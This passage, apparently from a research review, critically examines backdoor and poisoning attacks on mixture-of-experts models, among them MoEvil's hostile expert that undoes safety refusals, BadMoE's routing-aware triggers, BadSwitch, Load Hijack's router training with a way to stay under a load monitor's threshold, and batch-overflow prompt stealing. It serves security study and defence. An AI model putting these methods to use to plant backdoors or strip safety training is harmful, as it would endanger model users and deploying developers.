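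In some vision models, each expert accepts only a limited number of patches, so every expert in a layer may skip the patch that contains the trigger. An attacker who understands the routing can put the trigger where the right experts are likely to select it, rather than leaving this to chance.

Chan and colleagues also tested a defence called fine-pruning. The defender removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, hoping that the backdoor depends on them, and then fine-tunes the rest of the model on clean data. According to the January 2026 version, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of a trigger that ignores routing from 96.6% to 1.9%, but it reduced BadPatches' success rate only from 100% to 23.1%. The fullest version gives results for V-MoE, an image model from Google, where the success rate fell from 63.6% to about 4% for the trigger that ignores routing, and from 93.3% to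 between 31% and 35% for BadPatches.

The V-MoE figures alone would leave some doubt, because BadPatches was the stronger attack before the defence. In the January figures, the two triggers start almost level, but a large gap still appears after the defence. This fits the argument that clean fine-tuning barely corrects experts that clean inputs seldom reach. It could also have a simpler cause, such as one trigger producing a larger change inside the model and so taking more training to erase. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring how often clean pictures reach the experts that process each trigger, then comparing equally strong triggers for which that frequency differs.

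A success rate of 23% or 35% after fine-pruning is still a serious problem, because an attacker who can submit several pictures needs only one to work. If each attempt on the defended V-MoE had an independent one-in-three chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 87% of the time.

### One poisoned expert in an assembled model

Developers can also build a mixture-of-experts model from several language models that other people have fine-tuned. They use each model's feed-forward networks as the experts in every layer, then train the combined model so that its routers learn which expert suits which text. Kim, Na and colleagues, in *MOEVIL*, call this a practical way to save training costs. They cite Branch-Train-Mix, a method from Facebook AI Research; MergeKit, a public tool; and Dataloop AI, a company that has deployed models built this way.

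Each supplier therefore provides one expert in every layer. Kim and colleagues, from KAIST and Samsung Research, studied what happens if one supplier is hostile, in a paper presented at the 2025 Annual Computer Security Applications Conference. Their attacker publishes a model that is good at a task such as mathematics and waits for a developer to adopt it. The attacker knows that developers usually reuse the feed-forward networks, but doesn't know the router's design and has no access to the assembly or later training. Only one expert is hostile, and all the others come from models with safety training.

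This attack also differs from the others in its aim, which is to make the assembled model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. It has no secret trigger, so any user who makes a harmful request can benefit from it, and by the usual definition it is poisoning but not a backdoor.

Earlier methods for making a single model harmful worked poorly in this setting for two reasons. The layer combines the hostile expert's output with that of safe experts, which dilutes it. The hostile expert also may not run at all, because the developer trains the routers on the experts' own subjects, such as mathematics or programming, and from these texts the routers don't learn to send harmful requests to any particular expert.

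MoEvil addresses both problems before the attacker releases the model. Additional training strengthens the expert's preference for harmful answers over refusals, so that its influence survives the averaging. The attacker also trains the model to represent the opening of a harmful answer much as it represents an answer in its own subject, such as mathematics. When the developer later trains a router to send mathematics to this expert, the router tends to send it the beginnings of harmful answers too, even though the attacker never modifies the router.

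The attack concentrates on the first few tokens of an answer because they largely determine whether a language model complies or refuses. Once the model has begun to comply, it usually continues, even if the router sends the later tokens to safe experts. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the opening tokens of harmful answers went to the hostile expert. That expert's usage could therefore look normal when measured over a whole answer.

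One hostile expert raised the harmfulness score of an assembled Llama model from 0.58 to 79.42. The expert lost less than 1% of its performance on its own task, and the assembled model kept its general abilities. Kim and colleagues report that the attack also works on models assembled from Qwen models. This is strong evidence that an attacker who controls one expert can succeed without ever seeing the router. The result applies to models assembled from already trained experts, not to models such as OLMoE, whose developers trained all the experts together from the start.

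A developer could easily discover the problem with a standard set of harmful requests, since there is no secret trigger to guess and the test would reveal the difference between scores of 0.58 and 79.42. Because the model is divided into experts, the developer could then leave out each supplier's experts in turn and repeat the test, which takes only eight runs for eight suppliers. The danger is greatest for developers who judge a supplied model only by its skill at the advertised task, where the hostile one does well. A poor safety score for the supplied model wouldn't prove bad intent, because many publicly shared fine-tuned models are unintentionally unsafe, as Kim and colleagues point out.

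Kim and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. First, they adapted their own attack method to build a defensive expert that attracts harmful requests and refuses them. This made the assembled model less harmful but did not fully cancel the effect of the hostile expert.

They then gave the assembled model safety training. The version that takes the least compute changes only the routers. It can make a model with a single hostile expert safe, but risks remain, especially when several experts are hostile. For example, if a layer has four experts and the router must choose two, it can always avoid a single hostile expert. But if three are hostile, every pair contains at least one of them, so no change to the router can keep them all out.

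Kim and colleagues conclude that developers need to train the experts together with the routers, which gives up some of the compute savings that made the assembly attractive. Training only the routers also leaves the harmful weights in the model. Later fine-tuning on a new subject could change the routing and send tokens back to the hostile expert.

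## Experiments that alter seldom-used experts

A hostile supplier must hope that a router it has never seen will send tokens to its expert, but a republisher has the finished router and can find out which inputs reach which experts before altering anything. BadMoE, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2025, takes advantage of this. They have since revised the paper, with different tasks, fairer comparisons and more cautious claims about why the attack works.

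### Choosing the experts, the trigger and the response

The attacker first measures how often one layer of the unmodified model uses each expert on clean examples of the target task, and provisionally picks the two least-used experts. Each token goes to K experts, so the usage figures in a layer add up to K. In Mixtral, where each token goes to two of eight experts, they total 200%.

Without changing any of the model's weights, the attacker then looks for a trigger that the router will send to those two experts. A search program tries short strings of tokens and ranks a string higher if the router gives the chosen experts high scores for it. A string also ranks higher if it is about as predictable as ordinary text from the task, which makes the trigger less noticeable. Wang and colleagues call the result a routing-aware trigger.

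This search can fail, because there may be no short string that reaches both experts. It then moves up the usage ranking one place at a time until it finds a pair that some trigger can reach. The altered experts are therefore not always the two least used, so a defender who inspects only the bottom two in each layer may miss them.

One trigger can work in many different inputs because routing depends heavily on the token itself. The first version of the paper cites earlier research in which the experts assigned to a given token were set early in pretraining and changed little afterwards. When Wang and colleagues inserted the trigger at random positions in different film reviews, OLMoE routed it to the same two experts.

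In the last stage, the attacker inserts the trigger into 1% of the training examples and replaces their answers with the desired output. The attacker then fine-tunes only the two chosen experts and the attention layers, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns small additions to them. Two experts are 0.8% of the 256 in Mixtral, 0.2% of the 1,024 in OLMoE and 0.1% of the 1,728 routed experts in DeepSeek-MoE. The router stays unchanged, and the released model runs with standard inference.

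### Success rates

The revised paper tests BadMoE on the same three models and six tasks as the older poisoning methods. The tasks use five datasets because the insult and refusal tasks both use Alpaca. Each result is again an average over three training runs.

BadMoE succeeded more than 98% of the time on most combinations of model and task, and performance on clean inputs held up. It did worst at the task involving emotions in tweets, with average success rates of 61.6% on Mixtral and 76.3% on OLMoE. The best older method on Mixtral, VPI, reached 58.9%, less than three points below BadMoE. On OLMoE, the best older method reached 53.8%, more than 22 points below. BadMoE has little advantage where ordinary poisoning already succeeds nearly every time, as VPI does on SST-2 and IMDB.

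The first version reported much higher rates on the tweets, 91.6% for Mixtral and 99.6% for OLMoE. Its training set for this task had 3,257 examples, so 1% came to about 33 poisoned examples, compared with 20 in a set of 2,000, which may explain part of the difference. The first version also seems to have counted triggered inputs whose correct label was already the attacker's target, which would raise the measured rates.

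The results for the older methods suggest this. On IMDB, nine of their twelve success rates were within two percentage points of 50%, about what a model with no backdoor would score under that rule. On AGNews, which has four topics, LWP, a method that poisons the early layers, scored between 24.6% and 25.1% on all three models. These attacks almost certainly failed completely. A 50% success rate on IMDB in the first version is therefore not comparable to a 50% success rate in the revised version.

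The first version also favored BadMoE by letting it train two experts in addition to the attention steps, while the older methods trained only the attention steps. In the revised version, every method trains the same parts. On IMDB, the success rate of BadNets rose from 50.0% to 97.3% with Mixtral and from 51.0% to 90.3% with DeepSeek-MoE, even though the scoring had become stricter. With OLMoE, it remained low at 42.6%. BadMoE lost much of its original lead on this dataset, though the added experts may not explain all of the improvement in BadNets because other settings also changed between the versions.

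### Whether low usage matters

Wang and colleagues tested whether a backdoor attack works better through seldom-used experts than through heavily used ones, and the result differed between tasks. On AGNews with Mixtral, the attack succeeded 100.0% of the time through heavily used experts and 99.6% through seldom-used ones. On the insult task, it succeeded 84.5% of the time through heavily used experts and 97.8% through seldom-used ones.

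Mixtral is a weak test of the idea because it has no nearly idle experts. Its two altered experts each ran for about a fifth of clean tokens, so the other six must have averaged about 26%. Choosing high-usage experts instead of low-usage ones changes much less in Mixtral than it would in OLMoE.

The 13-point gap on the insult task is harder to dismiss, but it may have little to do with how often the experts are used. Each pair of experts needs its own trigger, so an experiment that changes the experts also changes the trigger. The search may have found a better trigger for one pair than for the other.

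In a similar test in the first version, Wang and colleagues picked the two experts at random and then searched for a trigger to reach them. On AGNews, the success rate was 99.4% on Mixtral and 98.6% on OLMoE, compared with 100% on both for the least-used experts. They put more weight on clean accuracy, which in OLMoE was 92.1% with random experts and 92.6% after ordinary training on clean data. They called this a noticeable drop and concluded that poisoning busy experts harms the model. The percentages imply a test set of 800 articles, so the drop is only four articles, and the margin of error on each figure is nearly two points.

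The OLMoE backdoor in the two experts used most on SAMSum worked almost every time on Alpaca. One of the two ranked near the middle in usage on Alpaca, so the backdoor needed neither experts that are seldom used in general nor a pair that is used especially little on the target task.

Low usage could still help an attacker by keeping clean inputs away from the altered weights. If a Mixtral router chose every pair of experts equally often, 46% of tokens would reach at least one altered expert when two were altered, and 64% would when three were. In the first version, raising the number of altered experts to three slightly reduced the success rate on Mixtral. Wang and colleagues suggest that clean inputs were reaching the altered experts more often and weakening the attack.

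The same version reports experiments that altered experts in different layers of Mixtral. The attack was effective in almost every layer, and altering experts in layers 8 to 24 reduced clean accuracy the least. An auditor therefore can't safely limit the search to a few layers.

Even a small alteration can have side effects on other tasks. Wang and colleagues used SST-2 to plant backdoors in models, then had the models classify Amazon products. With BadMoE, OLMoE's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 55.7%, and Mixtral's from 82.8% to 77.5%. OLMoE's accuracy fell further with BadNets, to 41.7%, although BadNets altered no experts. With LWP it fell to 54.5%, about the same as with BadMoE. On SAMSum, however, the BadMoE models wrote better summaries than the original models did. The original models had no further training, so fine-tuning on SST-2's film reviews could have caused these changes without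 any backdoor.

### The trigger compared with the experts

BadMoE trains some experts as well as the attention steps, chooses experts that are seldom used, and searches for a trigger that reaches them. The first version has enough results on AGNews to estimate what each of these three choices adds. The table gives attack success rates in per cent; a model without a backdoor would score about 25.

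| Parts trained | Trigger | Mixtral | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only (BadNets) | Rare word | 93.0 | 82.4 |
| Attention and two low-usage experts | Rare word | 96.0 | 89.4 |
| Attention and two random experts | Routing-aware | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Attention and two low-usage experts (BadMoE) | Routing-aware | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Training the two experts added 3 points on Mixtral and 7 on OLMoE. Replacing the rare word with a routing-aware trigger added another 4 points and 11 points. Choosing low-usage experts over random ones added about one point or less on each model. All these gains are small compared with the 93.0% and 82.4% an attacker could get by ignoring the experts.

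The trigger mattered far more on a harder task, in which Wang and colleagues tried to make OLMoE refuse to summarise SAMSum dialogues. They tested three handmade triggers, using the same training as for BadMoE. Each worked less than 1% of the time, while the routing-aware trigger worked 99.4% of the time. On AGNews, the same handmade triggers had worked between 84.8% and 98.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the long, informal dialogues make it hard for a model to link an ordinary trigger with the attacker's response.

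They also tried a simpler attack that trained every expert in the layer with a rare word as the trigger. On the tweets, it either damaged clean accuracy, as in DeepSeek-MoE, or failed to produce the attacker's output reliably, as in Mixtral. This seemed to favour training only two experts. But the experiment changed both the trigger and the number of experts, so its results don't show which change was responsible.

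On the insult task, the revised paper separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of which experts are trained. It tests the BadNets trigger and a routing-aware one, each with either the two selected experts trained or all of them. The BadNets trigger worked about 95% of the time or more with only the selected experts trained, and slightly more often with all of them trained. A routing-aware trigger could therefore add at most about five points, and limiting the training to two experts did not raise the success rate.

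The comparison also reports attack success after a word filter, which deletes words that make a sentence less fluent before the model receives it. Robustness to this filter depends on the trigger, because the filter works only on the text and training particular experts can't protect a trigger that has been deleted.

Results from the first version indicate how much the trigger's wording matters. Three older methods used the same rare word as a trigger but trained the model in different ways. On SST-2 with OLMoE, the filter cut their success rates from 82–100% to 59–62%, while BadMoE's fell only from 100% to 97.5%. Because the scoring has a floor of about 50%, a rate of 59% means the trigger still changed the label of only about one in five negative reviews.

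This protection depends little on routing. The search favours fluent triggers, but an attacker can find those without it. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. SST-2 reviews averaged 1,368 with the rare word inserted, 934 with BadMoE's trigger and 910 with an ordinary English sentence as the trigger. An attacker who used such a sentence against a dense model would probably evade this kind of filter just as well.

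BadMoE was also more reliable when users worded their instructions differently from the attacker. On Mixtral, a reworded instruction left its success rate at 98.4% on SST-2 and 74.6% on AGNews, while BadNets fell to 9.6% and 3.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this reliability to the link between the trigger and the altered experts. However, RIPPLe, an older method that altered no experts and used the same rare word as BadNets, still succeeded 85.9% of the time on SST-2. If half the SST-2 reviews were positive, the 9.6% rate also means that the BadNets model no longer answered "Positive" for most of the positive ones, so the new wording evidently disrupted its normal answers as well as its backdoor.

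BadMoE's backdoor also transferred well to longer texts. In the first version, a backdoor planted in OLMoE with SST-2 lost less than two points when Wang and colleagues tested the model on IMDB without further training. The average IMDB review is about 17 times as long as the average SST-2 sentence, so the trigger made up a much smaller part of the input.

### What the altered experts do

Training changed the attention layers as well as the two experts, so the backdoor may not depend on those experts. Wang and colleagues therefore examined the inside of the finished models, first measuring how far the trigger shifts the routing. On average, the trigger raised the probability that the router gave to the two altered experts by only 0.29 to 0.51 percentage points.

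Dilution may account for part of this, because a large change on the trigger tokens can look small when averaged over the whole prompt. If the average covers all 50 tokens of a prompt and two of them belong to the trigger, a 10-point rise on each trigger token raises the average by only 0.4 points.

Even so, redirecting tokens seems to be the smaller part of the mechanism. In DeepSeek-MoE, the trigger increased the size of one altered expert's output far more than it increased how often that expert ran. This is consistent with the BadNets trigger succeeding without any search for a route to the selected experts. Training can make an expert respond strongly to a trigger that reaches it only occasionally.

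Measurements like these only show correlation, so finding out what the backdoor depends on requires an intervention. On 200 triggered inputs, restoring the two altered experts to their original state reduced successful attacks to zero, as did silencing them. The altered experts were therefore essential to the attack in this test, although zero successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

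Restoring the experts gives more convincing evidence than silencing them. A model with silenced experts might fail to produce the attacker's output simply because it has lost working parts, whereas restored experts work as they did before the attack. In the restoration test, the attention steps kept the changes from training but did not sustain the backdoor on their own. This is evidence against the idea that the attention steps carry most of BadMoE's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out the same idea for a model trained with the BadNets trigger.

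The altered experts were not sufficient either. When Wang and colleagues forced 200 clean inputs through them, none produced the attacker's output. The experts evidently respond to a pattern in the vectors that the trigger's tokens produce. The trained attention steps may help create that pattern before the tokens reach the experts, or carry the result to later tokens, but these interventions do not measure how much the attention steps contribute.

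Not every backdoor in a mixture-of-experts model is in its experts. The older methods in the first version changed only the attention steps, yet one of them, BadNets, reached 98.8% on SST-2 with both Mixtral and OLMoE, and 100% with DeepSeek-MoE. An auditor who restored every expert in one of those models would change nothing, because the attacker never altered them. BadMoE depends on two experts because the attacker chose to train them, and a republisher who expected auditors to inspect the experts could train other parts of the model instead.

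### From "dormant" to "task-underutilized"

In the first version, Wang and colleagues made stronger claims about experts than their evidence supported. They said they could "rigorously prove" that mixture-of-experts models contain a few "dominating experts", whose outputs determine the output of the whole layer. They described BadMoE as a way to promote "dormant" experts to this role.

The proof relied on the assumption that the vectors entering the experts follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed one Wikipedia document through a model and plotted 20 randomly chosen dimensions of the vectors. The plots looked roughly Gaussian, but the vectors as a whole may not be Gaussian even if each dimension is, and one document is a small sample.

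They also plotted the attacked layer's output for clean and triggered inputs. BadMoE separated the two groups more clearly than BadNets did, which they took as a sign of the altered experts' control over the layer. But BadNets had a success rate of nearly 100% on the same task without that separation, so a backdoor can evidently work without a visible shift in one layer. The shift also doesn't establish that two experts determine the model's answer.

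The revised paper replaces this argument with the more modest bound on the altered experts' direct effect. The evidence that the experts matter comes from the interventions, which apply to the backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested and don't establish a general property of mixture-of-experts models.

In the first version, Wang and colleagues also claimed to present the first backdoor attack on mixture-of-experts language models. They dropped that claim from the revised abstract, and in the revised text they describe BadSwitch, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, as the closest to BadMoE. Wang and colleagues say the main difference is that BadSwitch requires control over routing while the model is running.

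The change in wording matters most for auditors. "Dormant" suggests an expert that does nothing until the trigger arrives, which is untrue of a Mixtral expert that handles a fifth of clean tokens. The new term, "task-underutilized", means only that the expert is little used on a sample of the target task. The stealth claim has changed accordingly, from the altered experts staying largely inactive in normal use to the backdoor staying largely inactive on inputs without the trigger. The revised claim can be true even if the expert runs all the time.

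## Experiments that alter or constrain the router

BadMoE leaves the router unchanged and searches for a trigger that the router already sends to the chosen experts. An attacker can also make the routing fit the trigger. BadSwitch, which Zhao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, confines triggered inputs to selected experts during training. Load Hijack, a 2026 attack, trains the router itself.

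### How BadSwitch chooses experts and confines inputs

The attacker first fine-tunes the model on clean and triggered examples with ordinary routing, and records each expert's gradients separately for the two groups. If $g_t$ is the expert's average gradient on triggered examples and $g_c$ its average gradient on clean ones, its sensitivity score is

$$\|g_t - g_c\| + \alpha \, \frac{\|g_t\|}{\|g_c\| + \epsilon}$$

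α sets the weight of the second term, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With α = 0.5, an expert whose two gradients point the same way and have lengths 3 and 1 scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. If both lengths were 1, it would score 0.5.

Sensitivity is different from low usage, although an expert can have both. An expert that clean examples rarely reach has a small $g_c$, so the second term is large if triggered examples do reach it.

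In each layer with routed experts, the BadSwitch attacker keeps a cluster of the most sensitive ones, three times as many as the router picks for a token: 3 of the 8 experts in Switch Transformer, 12 of 60 in the Qwen model and 18 of 64 in DeepSeek-MoE. These clusters cover between 20% and 38% of the layer's routed experts, whereas BadMoE alters two experts in one layer. An auditor who looks only for backdoors confined to a handful of experts could therefore miss BadSwitch.

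The same training run also produces the trigger. The attacker adds an adjustable vector to the poisoned examples, lets training optimise it, and then replaces it with the real tokens whose vectors are most similar.

In the last stage, the attacker trains the model again, letting the router choose from all the experts for clean examples but only from the cluster for triggered ones. Suppose a router that picks one expert gives four experts scores of 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for a token in a triggered example, and the cluster contains only experts 3 and 4. The router would normally choose expert 1, but the restriction sends the token to expert 3, which then learns the attacker's response.

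### Success rates and clean accuracy

Zhao and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples. The table gives results for three of their four tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Task | Accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with BadSwitch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | SST-2 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Switch Transformer | AGNews | 88.3 | 91.5 | 99.5 |
| Switch Transformer | ELI5 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
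| Qwen1.5-MoE | SST-2 | 95.0 | 93.6 | 98.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | AGNews | 88.9 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | ELI5 | 100.0 | 59.4 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | SST-2 | 71.7 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | AGNews | 63.6 | 54.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | ELI5 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 73.1 |

The fourth task used C4, a large collection of web text, and produced the lowest success rate, 52.85% on the Qwen model. The highest rate across all the tasks was 100%.

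At the same poisoning ratio, BadSwitch's main advantage over BadNets and VPI is higher clean accuracy on the classification tasks. On SST-2 with Switch Transformer, its clean accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 51.0% for both older methods. According to the abstract, BadSwitch has the highest clean accuracy of all the methods, but this is not true on ELI5, where VPI kept 93.9% on the Qwen model and 84.8% on DeepSeek-MoE, compared with BadSwitch's 59.4% and 66.7%.

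Extra training may account for part of BadSwitch's advantage. The method trains the model twice and takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as ordinary poisoning. On DeepSeek-MoE, its clean accuracy on SST-2 was 23 points higher than that of the reference model, which appears to have been undertrained.

The figures also depend on when training stops. For Switch Transformer on SST-2, the 90.4% success rate comes from the first of ten passes through the data in the last stage. Over the next nine passes, the success rate varied between 69.9% and 85.7%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues quote the 90.4% together with a clean accuracy of 89.9%, but the model reached that accuracy only on the eighth pass, when the attack succeeded 82.9% of the time. An attacker can release whichever version works best, so the high figure is attainable. But comparing variants of the attack is risky when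 the success rate of a single variant can differ by 20 points between passes.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack on three tasks they call more complex, all with Switch Transformer. The attack inserted errors into news summaries 60.0% of the time and replaced creative writing with a set phrase 93.6% of the time. It succeeded 90.2% of the time in a task described as leaking private data, although the model only repeated the prompt it had just received.

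### How much the restriction adds

To choose the size of the cluster, Zhao and colleagues varied it on Switch Transformer with SST-2.

| Experts in the cluster | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 72.7 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| 5 | 53.5 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 88.9 | 87.0 |

A cluster of eight includes every expert in the block and so removes the restriction. Attack success was 3.4 points lower than with a cluster of three, and clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher. The test had about 400 triggered examples, too few to distinguish 87.0% from 90.4% reliably, and the gap is far smaller than the variation between passes. On this evidence, confining triggered inputs to sensitive experts brought little or no benefit. The collapse in accuracy with clusters of one, two or five experts follows no clear pattern and suggests unstable training.

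A rule that permits every expert has no effect, so the 87.0% is a success rate under standard inference. It shows that Switch Transformer can be backdoored without outside control of its routing. But that version of the attack is close to ordinary poisoning, with an optimised trigger and an extra round of training.

Zhao and colleagues rely more on a comparison with randomly chosen clusters. The attack succeeded 53.4% of the time with one such cluster and 42.0% with another, with clean accuracies of 81.5% and 82.5%, respectively. They conclude that choosing experts by their gradients is crucial.

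The random clusters show that the choice of cluster matters once the restriction is in place, though there were only two trials. They don't show that the restriction helps the attack. Since only experts that run receive gradients, an expert with strong gradients on triggered examples must be one the router already picks for them. The sensitive cluster may therefore consist largely of experts that triggered inputs would have reached anyway, which would explain why removing the restriction changed so little. A random cluster forces the tokens away from those experts, and that alone could weaken the attack.

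In other parts of the ablation, Zhao and colleagues ranked experts by four simpler measures of gradients or activity. The attack then succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%. They also tried two fixed triggers in place of the learned one. The success rate dropped to 21.3% with the first and was 100% with the second, but clean accuracy with the second was 49.9%.

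### The failed re-run

In the revised BadMoE paper, Wang and colleagues compared BadSwitch with other attacks. They followed the original BadSwitch paper and its released code as closely as they could, including the 50% poisoning ratio, trigger length and cluster size. But they tested the finished models under standard inference, without the routing rule. The average attack success rates over three runs were very low.

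| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | AGNews | Twitter | Insult | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 6.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| OLMoE | 7.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 9.3 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Many of these rates are little higher than a classifier's ordinary mistakes would produce. Only two of the results, both on DeepSeek-MoE, can be compared directly with the original paper. Zhao and colleagues report rates of 100% on both SST-2 and AGNews, while the re-run gives 9.3% on SST-2 and 1.1% on AGNews.

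Wang and colleagues explain that, without BadSwitch's intervention in the routing, the router does not reliably choose the experts that learned the backdoor. In the example with four experts, expert 3 learned the response, but the router goes back to expert 1 once the rule is removed. Training may not correct this. If the rule excludes experts before the softmax, their scores have no effect on the layer's output, so training on triggered examples does not directly lower those scores.

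This could explain the original 100% only if the rule was on during the original tests, and Zhao and colleagues don't say whether it was. They present the rule as part of the last training stage, but define it as a policy that applies whenever the input contains a trigger. Wang and colleagues, who worked from the code, say BadSwitch requires control over routing at inference. The company in the original attack scenario would have that control because it runs its own service.

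One proposed use of BadSwitch would require the router to have learned the path. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant a trigger as a watermark and submit it to a suspected copy of the model to prove theft. A thief would be unlikely to install a rule that helps the owner identify the copy, so the watermark could work only if the copied weights produced the response by themselves.

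The result with all eight experts weakens any claim that BadSwitch's components can't work under standard inference. It doesn't contradict the re-run, because a model trained without the restriction loses nothing when the restriction is absent at inference. The setups also differed, since Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Switch Transformer directly but compressed DeepSeek-MoE to 4-bit precision and trained it with LoRA.

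The router explanation may also be incomplete, because the re-run failed so thoroughly. The attention steps process every triggered token regardless of the rule, and the re-run trained them too. BadNets had succeeded on DeepSeek-MoE with the attention steps alone and far fewer poisoned examples, so one might expect at least some of the backdoor to survive. The attention steps may have come to depend on the confined experts, as they did in BadMoE. The trigger may also have been ineffective, or the re-run faulty.

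The clean accuracies suggest that something besides the rule differed. On AGNews, the BadSwitch models in the re-run scored about 96%, while models fine-tuned only on clean data scored about 92%. On IMDB, they scored 83% to 86%, compared with 96% to 97% for the clean models. Wang and colleagues gave BadSwitch its own training schedule, which could be the reason.

Scoring differences are too small to explain the gap. Even if Zhao and colleagues used the looser rule that also counts inputs whose true label is the target, a model without a backdoor would score far below 100%. The two groups also chose different target topics for AGNews, but the same target label for SST-2.

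Training one model with BadSwitch and measuring the attack's success with the rule on and off could settle most of this. Neither group's main results include that comparison. The original paper predates the re-run, and it is unclear whether its authors have replied. Until someone runs the test, the near-perfect success rates on DeepSeek-MoE and the Qwen model are sound evidence only of what a service operator could do, not of what an attacker could hide in a downloaded checkpoint.

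### Training the router to overload one GPU

A router can be trained to choose a path that depends on a trigger. *Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Load Hijack, an attack meant to slow a service down. When the experts are spread across several GPUs, each layer has to wait for the busiest one. The attacker republishes a model whose router sends triggered inputs to experts on the same GPU.

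Load Hijack changes only the routers' weights. BadMoE does not change those weights, although Zhang and colleagues say it does. In Load Hijack, the attacker puts the trigger at the start of the prompt, and the altered routers send the tokens after it to the target experts. The attention layers, which the attack does not modify, carry the trigger's influence to those tokens.

Zhang and colleagues first trained Mixtral's routers with an objective that only rewarded sending triggered text to two target experts in each layer. The routers learned to send all text to those experts, with or without the trigger, and adding the usual load-balancing term did not change this.

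They therefore divided the training into three stages. First, they lowered the routing mass on the target experts for ordinary text. Next, they used pairs of inputs that differed only in the trigger, and penalised the router unless the trigger raised that routing mass by a set margin. After this second stage, the target experts received 91.8% of expert selections for triggered text, but also 33.5% of those for ordinary text, compared with 24.5% in the original model. Finally, they trained the routers to match the original router's probabilities for each token of ordinary text, and limited any concentration that remained in particular layers. The target experts' share of selections then fell to 23.4% for ordinary text and rose to 94.5% for triggered text.

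The method also worked on OLMoE and the Qwen model. Across four text datasets, the target experts received 92.3% to 95.6% of selections when the trigger was present. Without it, their share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the original. No outside rule redirected tokens. BadSwitch trains the model to give the right output while a rule handles the routing, whereas Load Hijack makes routing the training objective. That difference could explain why Load Hijack's learned path works under standard inference and BadSwitch's apparently does not.

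The model was damaged even though its totals for expert usage were normal. Without the trigger, Mixtral's perplexity on C4 rose from 9.10 to 12.20 (lower is better). Its accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, fell by only 0.4 points, while the Qwen model lost about four points on each. An auditor who did not know the trigger could find the damage to Mixtral by comparing its perplexity on ordinary text with the original model's, but might miss it with a multiple-choice test.

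The trigger barely affected scores on those tests either. With it, Mixtral scored 73.6% on HellaSwag, compared with 73.8% for the original model, even though two experts in each layer were handling nearly all the computation. A drastic change in routing can evidently leave some kinds of output almost unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Mixtral on four GPUs, with two experts from each layer on each GPU. They estimate that the target GPU had 49 times as much expert computation as a comparison GPU under triggered traffic. The 99th-percentile time to first token rose to 1.43 times its normal level, and throughput fell by 14%. The slowdown was small relative to the imbalance, probably because expert computation is only part of serving a model. The target GPU's utilisation rose only from 45.7% to 50.4%, while the comparison GPU's fell from 45.2% to 31.4%.

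The attacker must know which experts share a GPU and keep sending triggered requests. The experiment used a fixed arrangement that the attacker knew in advance. An operator could break up the target group by moving experts between GPUs, but Zhang and colleagues exclude such deployments from their threat model.

One of the two defences tested was a monitor that counts the expert selections on each GPU over 24 prompts and divides the highest count by the average. It flags traffic when this ratio exceeds 1.3. The ratio averaged 1.04 for ordinary traffic and 3.78 when every prompt had the trigger, so the monitor separated the two easily without knowing the trigger. It also caught mixed traffic in which at least 20% of the prompts had the trigger, but at 10% the ratio was 1.21, below the threshold. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by sending fewer triggered prompts, presumably with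 less effect on the service.

After an alert, the operator can fine-tune the routers on ordinary text with a load-balancing term. On Mixtral, this took 2.8 hours and reduced the target experts' share of triggered selections from 94.5% to 24.3%, almost exactly its original level. Perplexity improved only to 11.15, so the repair removed the trigger's effect on routing but not all the damage to the model. An operator who has the original checkpoint could instead copy its routers back, since Load Hijack changes only the routers.

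### Interference between inputs in a batch

Inputs can also disrupt one another in a model that nobody has tampered with. Servers process many inputs together in a batch, and some implementations limit how many tokens each expert will accept from it. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, give the usual limit as

$$C = \frac{N}{E} \, c$$

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, E the number of experts and c an adjustable capacity factor. With 800 tokens, eight experts and a factor of 1.05, each expert accepts 105 tokens. Any further token sent to a full expert skips the expert layer and continues through the model without that layer's processing.

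The answer to one user's prompt can therefore depend on what other users have sent. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that malicious queries could change a model's output on harmless queries in the same batch. This was a proof of concept in what they call a toy setting. The attack did not work on Mixtral in its default form, which has no capacity limit.

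Like Load Hijack, the attack by Hayes and colleagues crowds tokens into a few experts, but it requires no access to the weights and plants nothing in the model. The attacker's inputs must be in the same batch as the victim's, and the model must limit each expert's capacity. This limit prevents the delay that occurs when an overloaded expert processes every token, but it causes some tokens to miss their expert, which can change the answer.

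Batching can also leak information. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker can recover another user's full prompt from a two-layer version of Mixtral. The attack requires expert-choice routing, where each expert selects tokens from the whole batch. Under top-K routing without a capacity limit, each token's experts depend only on its own scores, so this channel does not exist.

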